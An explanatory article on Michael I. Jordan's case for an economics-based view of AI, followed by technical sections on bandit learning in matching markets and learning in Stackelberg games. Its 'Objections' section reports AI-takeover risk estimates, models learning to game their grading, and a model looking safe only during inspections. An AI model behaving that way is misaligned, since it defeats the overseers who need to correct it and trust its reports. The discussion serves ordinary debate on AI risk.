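# Michael I. Jordan's work on machine learning, markets and incentives

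## Jordan's case for economics in place of the AGI agenda

Michael I. Jordan is a computer scientist and statistician who works on machine learning, the study of programs that improve at a task by learning from data. He is a senior researcher at Inria Paris, part of France's national institute for computing research, and a professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley. Leading AI companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed general human cognitive ability. Jordan thinks this AGI agenda is a poor aim for the field. He would rather use tools from economics to build systems in which many people and machines, each with their own interests and knowledge, deal with one another to the benefit of all.

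Jordan trained in statistics and cognitive science and taught at MIT before Berkeley. His early work includes "mixtures of experts", a method in which several small learning programs split a task and another program selects which to use for each input. Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns publicly about the dangers of AI, co-wrote the 1991 paper on it. Schrepel, introducing an interview with Jordan on 30 November 2026 (*Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*), recalled that the journal *Science* had called him the most influential computer scientist in the world in 2016.

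The European Research Council funds Jordan's work on markets through the grant OCEAN. Five companies also fund it by supporting a chair, "Markets and Learning", through the Inria Foundation: Air Liquide (industrial gases), BNP Paribas Asset Management, EDF (electricity), Orange (telecommunications) and SNCF (railways). Jordan lists them in the acknowledgements of his July 2025 essay *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, where he makes his case most fully.

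### The argument

The case goes back to Jordan's 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He asked the field to tone down its claims and become an engineering discipline centred on human needs, according to the introduction to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a recorded conversation between Jordan and the psychologist Stephen José Hanson. His model was chemical engineering, whose founders learned to build factories at scale partly by trying and failing. The 2025 essay keeps that comparison and puts economics at the centre.

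Jordan's case begins with the claim that human intelligence is partly social. People get by because they can ask others, trade with those who know more, and draw on knowledge passed down through their culture. Jordan said in *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), a Thriving on Overload podcast interview, that he would not do very well on a desert island. The AGI agenda uses the single mind as its standard for intelligence, so in his view it leaves out much of what makes people capable and puts off dealing with the effects on society.

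Jordan then applies the same idea to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text. Billions of people wrote that text, and the model can form useful abstractions where their contributions agree. Jordan therefore finds it as reasonable to compare a language model to a culture as to a person. In the November 2026 interview, he discussed Wikipedia, where AI summaries have weakened the incentive to write. According to Schrepel's summary, he described a market in which value would flow back to contributors. This part of the argument concerns who deserves a share of the proceeds. It doesn't show that the models' abilities are limited, since human experts also learned nearly everything they know from other people.

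Jordan argues that markets are themselves intelligent, in the sense that they make decisions, create value, spread risk and keep working for long periods, even though no participant understands the whole. Markets also reduce uncertainty. Someone who forages for fruit may come home with nothing, but once a fruit market exists, a neighbour can count on the supply and open a pastry shop.

The best choice can also change when a whole group faces it. Jordan's example is a mouse in a maze whose left branch holds twice as much food as its right. A lone mouse does best by going left every time. Real mice go left only about two times in three, which makes sense when many mice share the food. Suppose 30 mice face 20 pieces of food on the left and 10 on the right. If all go left, each gets two thirds of a piece and the 10 pieces on the right go to waste. If each goes left with probability two thirds,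 about 20 end up on the left and 10 on the right, and each gets about one piece without anyone directing them.

Jordan concludes that designers should combine three ways of thinking. Computational thinking supplies algorithms and modular construction. Inferential thinking concerns what data can reveal about unseen cases, and with how much certainty. Economic thinking concerns incentives. Existing fields join these in pairs: machine learning joins computation and inference, econometrics joins economics and inference, and algorithmic game theory joins computation and economics. Jordan wants all three together, with social welfare, the total benefit to everyone involved, as an aim from the start. A road planner has this kind of aim when she tries to reduce total travel time, even if some drivers must slow down. She does not choose where people want to go, and Jordan likewise insists that designers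 should respect human goals rather than set them.

Jordan makes the same case in his 2026 talks. The abstract for a January lecture in Oxford, on OxTalks (2026), adds that participants may supply data, or be honest, only if it is in their interest. The London School of Economics lists a public lecture by Jordan for 21 October, with the economist Maximilian Kasy as discussant. Its announcement, *A collectivist, economic perspective on AI* (2026), distinguishes two levels of AI, the single machine and the network of people, machines and institutions around it. Jordan asks researchers to study both.

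His own example of such a design is a market for recorded music run by the company United Masters. Jordan sits on its board and consulted on the design. On an ordinary streaming service, as Jordan describes it, the platform collects the subscription and advertising money and has only a weak incentive to pass it on to musicians. United Masters connects musicians and listeners with brands that need music for their products and publicity. A machine-learning model finds a song that suits a brand, and the artist gets paid at that moment. The company measures how audiences react and other brands can see the results, so those that want to reach the same audience have a reason to approach the artist themselves.

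Jordan reports that United Masters has signed over 1.5 million musicians, that the NBA, Bose and State Farm use their music, and that the system has created jobs. Many musicians evidently think the offer is worth trying, but he gives no figures for what a typical one earns or how that compares with what streaming would have paid.

### The economic ideas

The technical work relies on a few concepts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. A *best response is* the action that gives a player the best result, given what the others do. If a friend is waiting at the north exit of a station, the best response is to go there. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant gains by changing behaviour alone. Supermarket shoppers come close to one when they move to shorter queues until all the queues are about equally long and switching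 no longer saves time. The thirty mice are also in equilibrium when twenty are on the left and ten on the right, because a mouse that changed sides would get slightly less than one piece.

An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. If buses get stuck in the same traffic as cars, no single commuter gains by switching to the bus, though all might arrive sooner if most of them switched.

Game theory predicts what players will do under given rules. *Mechanism design* works in reverse, starting from a desired outcome and looking for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. Parents do this when they let one child cut the cake and the other choose a piece. The child who cuts expects to get the smaller piece, and so cuts evenly.

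*Private information* is what one party to a transaction knows and the other does not (economists also speak of information asymmetry). A job applicant, for example, knows better than the employer how good a worker they are, and may have reason to hide it. Jordan stresses that this differs from ordinary statistical uncertainty because collecting a larger sample does not remove it.

One remedy uses a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader acts and a follower responds after seeing the action. An airline, for example, leads by posting its fares, and each passenger follows by choosing one. The airline does not know how urgently each passenger needs to travel, so it offers a menu of business and economy fares, and passengers sort themselves by what they pick. Jordan and his co-authors use Stackelberg games to study a three-layer market in personal data, and they adapt the menu into a statistical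 contract for a regulator deciding which self-driving cars may go on sale.

*Regret* measures the cost of learning. It is the reward a learner has lost over time, compared with a stated benchmark such as the best fixed choice. Take a commuter with two routes to work, one of which averages 30 minutes and the other 40. The commuter does not know this at first and has to try both. After 100 days, 15 of them on the slower route, the expected regret is 15 × 10 = 150 minutes. In general, if the best option yields an average reward m* and the option chosen on day t yields m(t), the regret after T days is

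R(T) = T·m* − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)].

Some regret is unavoidable, since a driver can't learn that a route is slow without driving it. A good learning method makes R(T) grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. The work on competing bandits, where several learners want the same options, measures success by regret.

### Objections

Hanson rebutted the 2018 essay in *AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing*. In the 2021 conversation that AIhub published, he described a Google team whose translation program worked astonishingly well although its builders knew little about grammar. Jordan said he did not think such work would be very successful in the real world. Hanson replied that it already was. Jordan then raised other objections. He called the game-playing programs of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a parlour trick. He praised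 its work on protein folding as good science but would not call it AI, because he saw it as combining optimisation with biological knowledge. He also rejected the plan of solving intelligence first and using it to solve everything else, pointing out that chemical engineers did not wait for an artificial mind to design their factories.

Hanson was right about whether the methods would work, though he too expected enthusiasm for ever larger networks to end in a backlash. Jordan has since partly conceded the point, telling Thriving on Overload in 2025 that the models at their present scale are better than one would have thought. He still objects to the goal. The success of the methods does not refute that objection, but it removes one reason for ignoring the goal, which was that nobody would get close to it.

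In a Machine Learning Street Talk interview of 21 May 2026, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, Jordan described the AI assistant as a secretary on one's shoulder, whispering all day. He thought this a bad business model and predicted that people would "turn the damn thing off". More than a billion people now use AI, and the revenue of leading developers such as Anthropic has grown rapidly, so the prediction looks wrong about demand for AI in general. It may be more accurate about the constant companion he described, because some of that revenue comes from people who give an AI agent a task and come back for the result. His doubts about the business are harder to dismiss, since leading developers have also made large losses.

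Jordan also doubts that language models handle uncertainty well. In 2025 he wrote that they only seem to reason about it, because they repeat the phrases people use when in doubt. He judged them far behind humans at such reasoning, and untrustworthy for high-stakes decisions until researchers made uncertainty a central concern. In November 2026 he told Schrepel that the models have no error bars, the ranges statisticians use to show how far off an estimate may be.

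A system can get many answers right without its users knowing how far to trust a given one. Jordan's group found an example when it used AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to test whether a certain structural property is associated with phosphorylation, a chemical change that affects a protein's activity. There was too little laboratory data to settle the question. With 200 million predicted structures, the group got a very narrow range for the strength of the association, but that range was far from the true value, Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk. AlphaFold is accurate overall, but had probably been trained on few proteins of the relevant kind.

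The group's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of real measurements to correct a large set of predictions. To estimate an average, for example, the method adds the mean of all the predictions to the mean of (measured value − predicted value) in the small set. The range around the estimate allows for the uncertainty in both means. The AlphaFold case shows that a very good model can mislead on a new question without warning. It does not prove that chatbots fail in the same way, since Jordan himself says AlphaFold is unlike a language model.

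A more serious challenge comes from researchers who warn that people may soon lose control of AI, whatever its builders call their goal. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than real help, so they learn to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026)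 reports that Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. A company with no wish to build AGI, which only wanted capable agents to buy and sell on its behalf, could train them in the same way and run the same risk.

Jordan had replied to similar warnings from Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in the May interview. He called them science fiction and said they demoralise people in their twenties by telling them that they may choose between superintelligence and extinction. He worries more about the relation between labour and capital. He regards "AI safety" as a buzzword. He thinks safety comes from what engineers build around a model, and that they don't need to understand every detail of how it works. For example, a bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans could show a rejected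 applicant some fifty similar people, with and without loans, so that the applicant sees what to change. He also cites flying, and told Machine Learning Street Talk that crashes have become rare because autopilots do most of the flying and a human pilot can step in.

The aviation example assumes that people can still step in, which is the point in dispute. A pilot can take over because the autopilot does not resist and has not learned to look safe only during inspections. In Christiano's scenario, stepping in no longer works. Jordan told AIhub in 2021 that markets limit the harm bad actors can do, but this similarly assumes that every participant is weaker than the market and its enforcers. He says little about how likely the danger is. He does not see self-improving algorithms getting out of control, and he thinks the idea is not worth dwelling on whether or not it is true. That may be sound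 career advice for young people, but it does not answer Christiano's estimate. Still, a model that games its grading is a familiar kind of incentive problem to economists, and Jordan's group studies a similar problem, in which regulators test applicants who want to pass, so his methods may be more useful against the danger than his comments on it suggest.

The last objection is to the claim that social intelligence can be "naturally aligned with human welfare". If that held without further conditions, giving everyone an AI agent and letting the agents deal with one another should turn out well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) tested such arrangements in four simulated environments. Groups in which each user had a separate agent often did worse than groups that shared a single coordinating agent, though the size and direction of the gap varied with the model and the environment.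 Agents took part less over time, left work unfinished, or never received or acted on requests that concerned them. Appointing a team lead or adding guidance could recover the lost performance, but Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that shared workspaces will have either.

The result is awkward for Jordan because the central arrangement often won. He had told Thriving on Overload that a system that tells everyone where to go is "the Soviet Union" and does not work. He has a partial defence, since a coordinator does well when users tell it what they want, and he expects people with something to gain to withhold or distort the truth. Many of the failures in the experiments also came from poor communication and effort, which is weak evidence about how agents respond to well-chosen incentives. And Jordan wrote only that social intelligence "can be" aligned with welfare. In the same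 essay, he describes many internet markets as defective because they fail to reward creators or discourage harm. On that reading, "naturally" is the wrong word for the alignment, because it comes from good design.

Another experiment bears on Jordan's favourite comparison with traffic. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), human participants and AI agents received the same warning about what other drivers would do. Of the 240 people, 129 had average travel times below 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. The agents avoided the better road, probably because copies of one model draw the same conclusion from the same forecast. Jordan's mice also all follow one rule, but the rule is random, so they spread over both branches of the maze. The agents could have used a random rule too, but they did not do so on their own.

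## Matching markets whose members must learn what they want

Drivers choosing between roads don't know how good each road is, and a road gets worse as others take it. Jordan's work on matching markets studies a stricter version of this problem, in which each option can serve only one taker at a time. The recurring example is an online labour platform such as Upwork, where employers have a stream of similar tasks and learn how good a freelancer is only by hiring them. A freelancer who accepts one task has to turn down another.

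### Bandits and stable matchings

A single employer choosing among freelancers of unknown skill faces a *bandit problem*, in which a chooser repeatedly picks from several options ("arms") and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. An employer who always rehires the best freelancer so far may never find a better one, but constantly trying new people wastes tasks on poor ones. Good methods balance the two so that regret, the total reward lost compared with always hiring the best freelancer, grows only like the logarithm of the number of rounds. Ten times as many rounds then add a fixed amount to the regret.

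With several employers this benchmark no longer makes sense, because they can't all have the same freelancer. Economists instead use a *stable matching*, a pairing in which no employer and worker would both prefer each other to their current partners. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed how to find one when everyone knows their own preferences. Each employer proposes to its favourite worker. Each worker keeps only the best proposal so far and rejects the others. Rejected employers then propose to their next choice, and this continues until nobody is rejected.

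A market can have several stable matchings. When employers propose, the Gale–Shapley procedure gives every employer the best partner it has in any stable matching, and every worker the worst. The result is reversed when workers propose.

Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, combined the two ideas. Their market has N employers ("agents") and K workers ("arms"), with at least as many workers as employers. In each round, every employer tries to hire one worker. Each worker has a fixed and known ranking of the employers, perhaps based on pay. If several employers want the same worker, the one that the worker ranks highest wins and receives a random reward with average μᵢ(j) for employer i and worker j. The others receive no reward and learn nothing about how good the worker is.

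Liu and her co-authors needed two measures of regret, because an employer may have more than one stable partner. Write b(i) for employer i's best stable partner and w(i) for its worst. After T rounds,

regret against the best stable partner = T·μᵢ(b(i)) − employer i's expected total reward,

regret against the worst stable partner = T·μᵢ(w(i)) − employer i's expected total reward.

Suppose an employer's best stable partner is worth 5 a round and its worst is worth 4. If the employer always gets the worst, it has no regret measured against the worst stable partner, but its regret measured against the best grows by 1 every round.

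### Two ways to run the platform

One of the two platforms that Liu and colleagues analysed uses *explore-then-commit*. It first rotates the employers through the workers, so that no two employers try the same worker at once, until every employer has tried every worker h times. The employers then rank the workers by average reward, the platform runs Gale–Shapley once, and everyone keeps the partner it assigns.

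The difficulty lies in choosing h. Let Δ be the smallest gap in the market between the value of an employer's best stable partner and the value of a worker that the same employer likes less. The chance that some employer makes a harmful ranking error is at most NK·exp(−hΔ²/4), which becomes small once h is large compared with 1/Δ². The authors set

h = (4/Δ²)·log(1 + TΔ²N/4),

or h = 1 if the formula gives less. Every employer then has logarithmic regret against its best stable partner. With three employers, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.5, each employer has to try each worker about 121 times. If the gap is 0.25, it takes about 394 tries. But the operator of a new market has no way of knowing Δ, which depends on the preferences that the employers have yet to learn.

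The other platform does without this knowledge. In round t, each employer gives each worker an *upper confidence bound*, which is the average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

average reward + √(3·log t / (2 × number of times hired)).

A worker whom the employer has never hired gets an infinite bound. Every round, the employers rank the workers by these bounds and the platform runs Gale–Shapley again. A lone employer using this method overrates workers it has rarely hired, so it hires them, which shrinks the bonus and corrects the error. For the market, Liu and colleagues proved that regret grows at most in proportion to NK·log(T)/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap between the values any employer places on two workers. The guarantee covers only regret measured against the employer's worst stable partner.

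### How one employer's mistake costs another

An example with three employers and three workers shows why the guarantee can't be stronger. These are the true preferences, best first:

| Employer | Ranks the workers | Worker | Ranks the employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | 3, 1, 2 |

If the employers know their preferences, each proposes to a different worker and the procedure ends at once, matching 1 with A, 2 with B, and 3 with C. Now suppose employer 3 wrongly ranks A above C.

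1. Employers 1 and 3 propose to A, and employer 2 proposes to B. Worker A prefers employer 3 and rejects employer 1.
2. Employer 1 proposes to B, who prefers it to employer 2 and rejects employer 2.
3. Employer 2 proposes to A, who prefers it to employer 3 and rejects employer 3.
4. Employer 3 proposes to C, who accepts.

Employer 3 ends up with C, its true favourite, and loses nothing. But it never gets to hire A, so it never learns that it has overrated A, and A's bonus never shrinks. The same chain of rejections therefore repeats every round, and employers 1 and 2 get their second choices each time. Liu and colleagues simulated this market with a gap of 0.05 between C and A for employer 3, and a gap of 1 between first and second choice for the other two. The regret of employers 1 and 2 against their best stable partners grew linearly.

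The bad matching is also stable. Workers A and B now have the employers they like best, so neither would leave for another employer. Nobody has any regret by the weaker measure, and the theorem holds.

A still smaller market shows how one employer's close call can become another's large loss. Both workers prefer employer 1. Employer 1 likes A better than B, but only by 0.01, while employer 2 likes B better than A by 1. To tell two workers apart at a gap of 0.01, employer 1 needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 trials. If the market lasts 10,000 rounds and employer 1 wrongly settles on B, it loses 100 in total. Employer 2 has to make do with A and loses 10,000. (The paper's text at one point assigns the larger regret to employer 1, but in its own set-up employer 2 bears it.)

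A lone learner avoids this problem because, although it needs about 1/Δ² trials to detect a small gap Δ, each mistaken trial loses only Δ, for a total loss of about 1/Δ. In a market, the trials may instead cause somebody else to lose much more per round, so regret can grow with 1/Δ². In these examples, sensible learning by each member is not enough for the market to learn well, even though Jordan calls markets intelligent.

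### Whether honesty pays

When employers propose and everyone reports their preferences once, no single employer can get a better partner by lying. This classical result also holds for explore-then-commit, where employers have no say in which workers they try. When employers submit new rankings every round, a liar has more ways to influence the outcome, because a false report in one round can change which workers rivals hire and therefore what those rivals believe in later rounds.

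Liu and colleagues proved a limit on what such an employer can gain. If all the others rank by their upper confidence bounds, no sequence of reports can earn it more than a logarithmic amount above what its best stable partner would have provided. When there is only one stable matching, honest ranking already comes within a logarithmic amount of that total, so misreporting gains at most a logarithmic amount. When there are several, honest ranking may leave an employer with its worst stable partner. Misreporting might then earn it more round after round, but Liu and colleagues left open whether this can happen.

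### Markets without a platform and markets with prices

Many online markets have no central body that assigns partners. In *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2020), Liu, Ruan and colleagues, again including Mania and Jordan, let employers choose for themselves after seeing who won each worker in the previous round. Each employer rules out workers who were last matched with an employer they prefer, then picks the remaining worker with the highest upper confidence bound.

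This rule can trap two employers in a loop. Suppose both start with worker A, who prefers employer 1. Employer 2 moves to B. Employer 1 has never tried B, so its bound for B is infinite. It therefore tries B too and loses, because B prefers employer 2. Both then return to A and the loop starts again. A random delay breaks the loop by making each employer repeat its last choice with some fixed probability.

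With the delays, regret against the worst stable partner grows at most in proportion to the square of log T. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the number of employers, but the algorithm did much better in simulations than the bound suggests. If all workers rank the employers alike, the bound improves to log T with a moderate constant. In that case no employer can gain much by using a different method, although one may gain by doing so under general preferences.

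Real employers also pay their workers, and payments can keep a match stable. *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, including Jordan, 2021) studies a platform that sets payments as well as partners. In the paper's example, a customer named Charlene values Percy's service at 9 and Quinn's at 12. The work costs Percy 5 and Quinn 10, so Charlene and Percy can create a benefit of 4 between them, and Charlene and Quinn only 2. In a stable outcome, Charlene hires Percy at a price between 5 and 7.

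Suppose the platform overestimates what Charlene and Quinn can gain and pairs them at a price of 11. Charlene nets 1 and Percy nets 0, though together they could have 4. To stop them from leaving, the platform would have to pay them the missing 3. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this amount Subset Instability and proved that it equals the smallest subsidy that would make an outcome stable. They use it to measure regret, so total regret over time is what the platform would have to pay to keep everyone while it learns.

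With upper confidence bounds and N participants present in each of T rounds, the total grows at most like N·√(NT), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do substantially better without further assumptions, so learning is harder per member in a larger market. If participants fall into a fixed number of types with the same tastes, the total grows only like √(NT), and a large platform can learn efficiently. The model assumes that participants report their experience truthfully, so it leaves out the strategic behaviour that the 2019 paper had begun to study.

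### Later algorithms and the best bounds

Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, removed the main weakness of explore-then-commit, the need to know Δ in advance. In their algorithm, employers take turns trying the workers until every employer can tell its top choices apart, and then run Gale–Shapley among themselves. The algorithm needs no central platform, and regret against the best stable partner is at most of order K·log(T)/Δ².

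The method depends on honest reports. Kong and Li (2024), in *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility*, described an employer whose best stable partner is the worker it likes least. If it always claims to be unsure, exploration never ends, and it keeps hiring workers it prefers to any it could keep in a stable matching. Its gain and the others' losses both grow in proportion to T. In their new version, each employer settles on its current favourite as soon as it has found one, without waiting for the rest. The regret bound is larger, but no single employer can improve its final partner by misreporting, though the theorem does not rule out some gain along the way.

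How far the bounds could still fall depends on the market. In 2021 Sankararaman and co-authors showed that, when all workers rank the employers alike, no algorithm can beat an order of N·log(T)/Δ² + K·log(T)/Δ. Wang and Li (2025), in *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, reached that limit. The employer whom all workers prefer learns as if it were alone, the next one learns among the workers that remain, and so on down the ranking. With 10 employers, 1,000 workers and a gap of 0.1, leaving out log T and constants, the bound falls from 100,000 to 11,000. For general markets the best upper bound is still Kong and Li's, and nobody has shown whether it can come down in the same way. (The exact definition of Δ differs a little between papers.)

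Another way to improve the bounds is to learn only the preferences needed to find a stable matching. In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability*, Basu (2025) has the platform explore until it finds a super-stable matching, one that will be stable however the remaining uncertainty turns out. In one of his examples, each employer has two favourite workers it can barely tell apart, but one of them ranks that employer last. The employer can't keep that worker, so it doesn't need to learn which of the two it prefers. If the two differ by 0.01, the regret bound depends on a gap of about 0.97 rather than 0.01, which makes it more than 9,000 times smaller. Workers in this model also have to learn their preferences. However, the guarantee is again only against the worst stable partner.

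*Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets both sides learn. In each round, every job seeker interviews at two firms and chooses one to apply to. Interviews give both sides some information without using up the round, which is enough for total regret to stop growing. A firm may also leave a post vacant for a round. If it has turned away a good applicant by mistake, the applicant sees the vacancy and knows to try again. The regret doesn't include the time and effort spent on interviews, so the result suits a platform where people browse profiles better than one where they do long trial tasks.

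*Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (2026) studies a related problem in which both sides are unsure of their preferences. The platform only has to identify an optimal stable matching with high probability, and losses during the search don't count.

All these models assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (Lin, Mauras and colleagues, 2026) lets them change with the jobs on offer. The platform must learn each worker's lasting tastes for features such as pay and difficulty, while the jobs' features vary from round to round. A small change in one job can reverse one worker's ranking, rearrange the whole stable matching and cause other workers a large loss. If near-ties are rare, regret grows slowly, like a power of log T. When near-ties may be common, the best rate any algorithm can guarantee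 is about T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds. The jobs' rankings of the workers remain fixed and known, as in the 2019 model.

### Whether stability is the right aim

Jordan wants designers to aim at social welfare, but many of these theorems count only one side's rewards. Hosseini and Zhang (2024), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, looked for stable matchings that are good for both sides. Their example has four employers, four workers and four stable matchings, with these benefits:

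| Stable matching | Each employer | Each worker | Total | Worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for employers | 3.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 |
| First compromise | 2.5 | 1.7 or 1.8 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Second compromise | 1.5 | 3.0 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Best for workers | 0.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 0.5 |

A utilitarian, who wants the largest total benefit, would choose the second compromise, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who judges an arrangement by its worst-off member, would choose the first. Gale–Shapley finds neither, since it always favours the side that proposes. Hosseini and Zhang gave algorithms with logarithmic regret for both aims. Both aims require comparing one person's benefit with another's, and the utilitarian aim also requires more precise learning. Even when every ranking is correct, a small error in the estimated benefits can lead to the wrong matching.

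A stable matching can have a lower total benefit than an unstable one. In the earlier market with two employers, if employer 1 actually prefers B by 0.01, the only stable matching gives B to employer 1 and leaves employer 2 worse off by 1 per round than if it had B. Swapping the workers would raise the total benefit, unless the workers care a great deal about whom they work for, but employer 1 and B would then both prefer to be matched with each other. Payments can resolve the conflict, because employer 2 could outbid employer 1 for B. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, every stable outcome also has the largest possible total benefit. The case for aiming at stability is therefore stronger where money can change hands than in markets such as school admissions, where it can't.

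The experiments are mostly small simulations. Liu and colleagues used between two and twenty employers with computer-generated rewards, Wang and Li illustrated their method with three employers and five workers, and Hosseini and Zhang generated their markets at random. None of the three used data from a real market. Upwork and similar platforms motivate the work, but it is uncertain whether their users would accept the exploration the algorithms require. An employer with a deadline, for example, may not want to give 121 tasks to each of three freelancers before choosing one.

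## Learning in games where one side moves first

A bank that decides who gets a loan moves before its applicants, whereas the employers in a matching market all choose at the same time. The bank sets a rule, perhaps based on credit scores, and applicants who know the rule then change what the bank sees. Some sign up for many credit cards, which can easily raise their scores but doesn't make them more likely to repay. The bank built its rule from the records of people who weren't trying to satisfy it, so the rule predicts less well once people do try. Moritz Hardt and co-authors introduced this problem in 2016 under the name *strategic classification*.

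The bank and the applicants are playing a Stackelberg game, with the bank as leader and the applicants as followers. The bank wants the rule that will work best after applicants have adapted to it, which may differ from the rule that fits its past data best. Researchers usually assume that only the bank learns, finding this rule by trial and error, while applicants respond perfectly and at once.

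### The slower side leads

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, including Jordan, let both sides learn and conclude that the side that updates less often ends up as the leader. Suppose an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months. The provider leads, and spammers write emails that get past its filter. But if the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, any filter the spammers study is soon replaced. They do better to send emails that will lead the provider to train a filter that lets them through, so the spammers lead and the provider follows. A platform with enough computing power can therefore choose the order of play by choosing how often it updates.

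Ride-hailing drivers have led in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed drivers logging off together. The pricing algorithm raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then logged back on.

To state the results, write θ for the bank's rule and μ for the way applicants change their data. L(μ, θ) is the bank's average loss and R(μ, θ) the applicants'. The *Stackelberg risk* is the loss a leader can expect once the other side has responded:

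if the bank leads, L(μ\*(θ), θ), where μ\*(θ) is the applicants' best response to the rule θ;

if the applicants lead, R(μ, θ\*(μ)), where θ\*(μ) is the bank's best response to the changes μ.

The rule that minimises the first risk gives the bank's equilibrium. The changes that minimise the second give the applicants' equilibrium.

A slow ("proactive") bank can find its own equilibrium without knowing what applicants want. It varies its rule slightly at random, waits for applicants to adjust, measures its loss and shifts the rule to reduce it. If applicants have time to settle after each change, the bank's total excess loss over T changes grows at most in proportion to √d·T^(3/4), where d is the number of adjustable values in the rule. The theorem requires the bank's Stackelberg risk to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that small improvements can't leave the bank stuck at a poor rule. The bound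 on average excess loss also shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many changes. A bank that changed its rule every month would make only 120 changes in ten years.

Before applicants move again, a fast ("reactive") bank retrains until its rule is the best response to their current behaviour. If applicants learn to anticipate these reactions, the average losses of both sides approach those at the applicants' equilibrium. This result holds in the limit as the number of moves grows, and it gives no rate of convergence.

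### Why the bank may prefer to follow

In a simplified case of the paper's linear regression example, both sides can gain when applicants move first. The bank predicts an outcome from one feature, which applicants can inflate by up to 2 units. If they inflate it by m, the bank's best response is to give the feature a weight of 1/(1 + m²), so the applicants' predicted outcome rises by m/(1 + m²).

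When the bank leads, applicants take the weight as fixed and inflate by the full 2 units. The bank expects this and sets the weight at 1/5. Applicants gain 0.4, and the manipulation costs the bank 0.4 in accuracy. When applicants lead, they know that more inflation will make the bank trust the feature less. They stop at 1 unit, the bank sets the weight at 1/2, applicants gain 0.5 and the bank loses only 0.25. (The regression has no constant term, so the bank can't simply subtract the inflation that everyone shares.)

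Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. In their model, only people whose true label is negative, such as those who would not repay, manipulate their features. Whatever the original data look like, neither side does worse at the applicants' equilibrium than at the bank's, and in some cases both do better.

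The experiments used simulated data on 100 applicants and ran for 50,000 epochs. In each epoch, the slower side moved once and the faster side moved 200 times. When applicants could shift their single feature by up to 2 units and the expected share of positive labels was 10% or 50%, both sides did clearly better with the applicants leading. With a limit of 1 unit, or 90% positive labels, the two equilibria coincided. A second set of experiments used two features, 100 fast moves per epoch and a cost of manipulation instead of a fixed limit. The bank again did better as follower when this cost was low. The advantage shrank as the cost and the share of positive labels rose, and vanished at the highest values tested.

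These results treat the applicants as one player. A single applicant among thousands barely affects the bank's next rule, so each still gains by inflating as much as possible, even if all would be better off if everyone inflated less. The drivers overcame this problem by coordinating, which loan applicants would find harder. Zrnic and colleagues also assume that applicants can't choose their speed. If both sides wanted to lead and could slow down, each might wait for the other and nothing would happen.

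*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) reports a less favourable result for fast retraining. In its model, many banks choose between lenient, moderate and strict rules. Unqualified applicants can fake their data cheaply or pay more to become creditworthy, and strategies that have done well spread through the population. Faster retraining can then make faking the prevailing strategy among unqualified applicants. One likely reason for the difference is that these applicants copy what has worked and don't anticipate how banks will react. Banks in the model also tend to become strict, so even good applicants have to spend money to get a loan. Better detection of fakes reduces this cost. Telling rejected applicants how they could qualify, much as Jordan proposes, leads more of them to improve.

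### When an expert partner makes learning harder

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, by Zhao, Zhu, Jordan and colleagues (2023), showed that whether a leader learns faster from a follower who shares its goal depends on what the follower's help reveals. In each round of their model, the leader acts, the follower makes the best response for that round, and both receive the same reward. The follower knows exactly how rewards work, but the leader has to find out.

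Learning is easier when a robot can imitate a human expert. Suppose the robot drops goods somewhere in a factory and the expert carries them the rest of the way. The robot sees where the goods end up and can take them there next time. One round is enough if it sees the expert's action perfectly. With a noisy view, its total regret over T rounds grows only like (log T)², compared with √T for a robot that sees only rewards.

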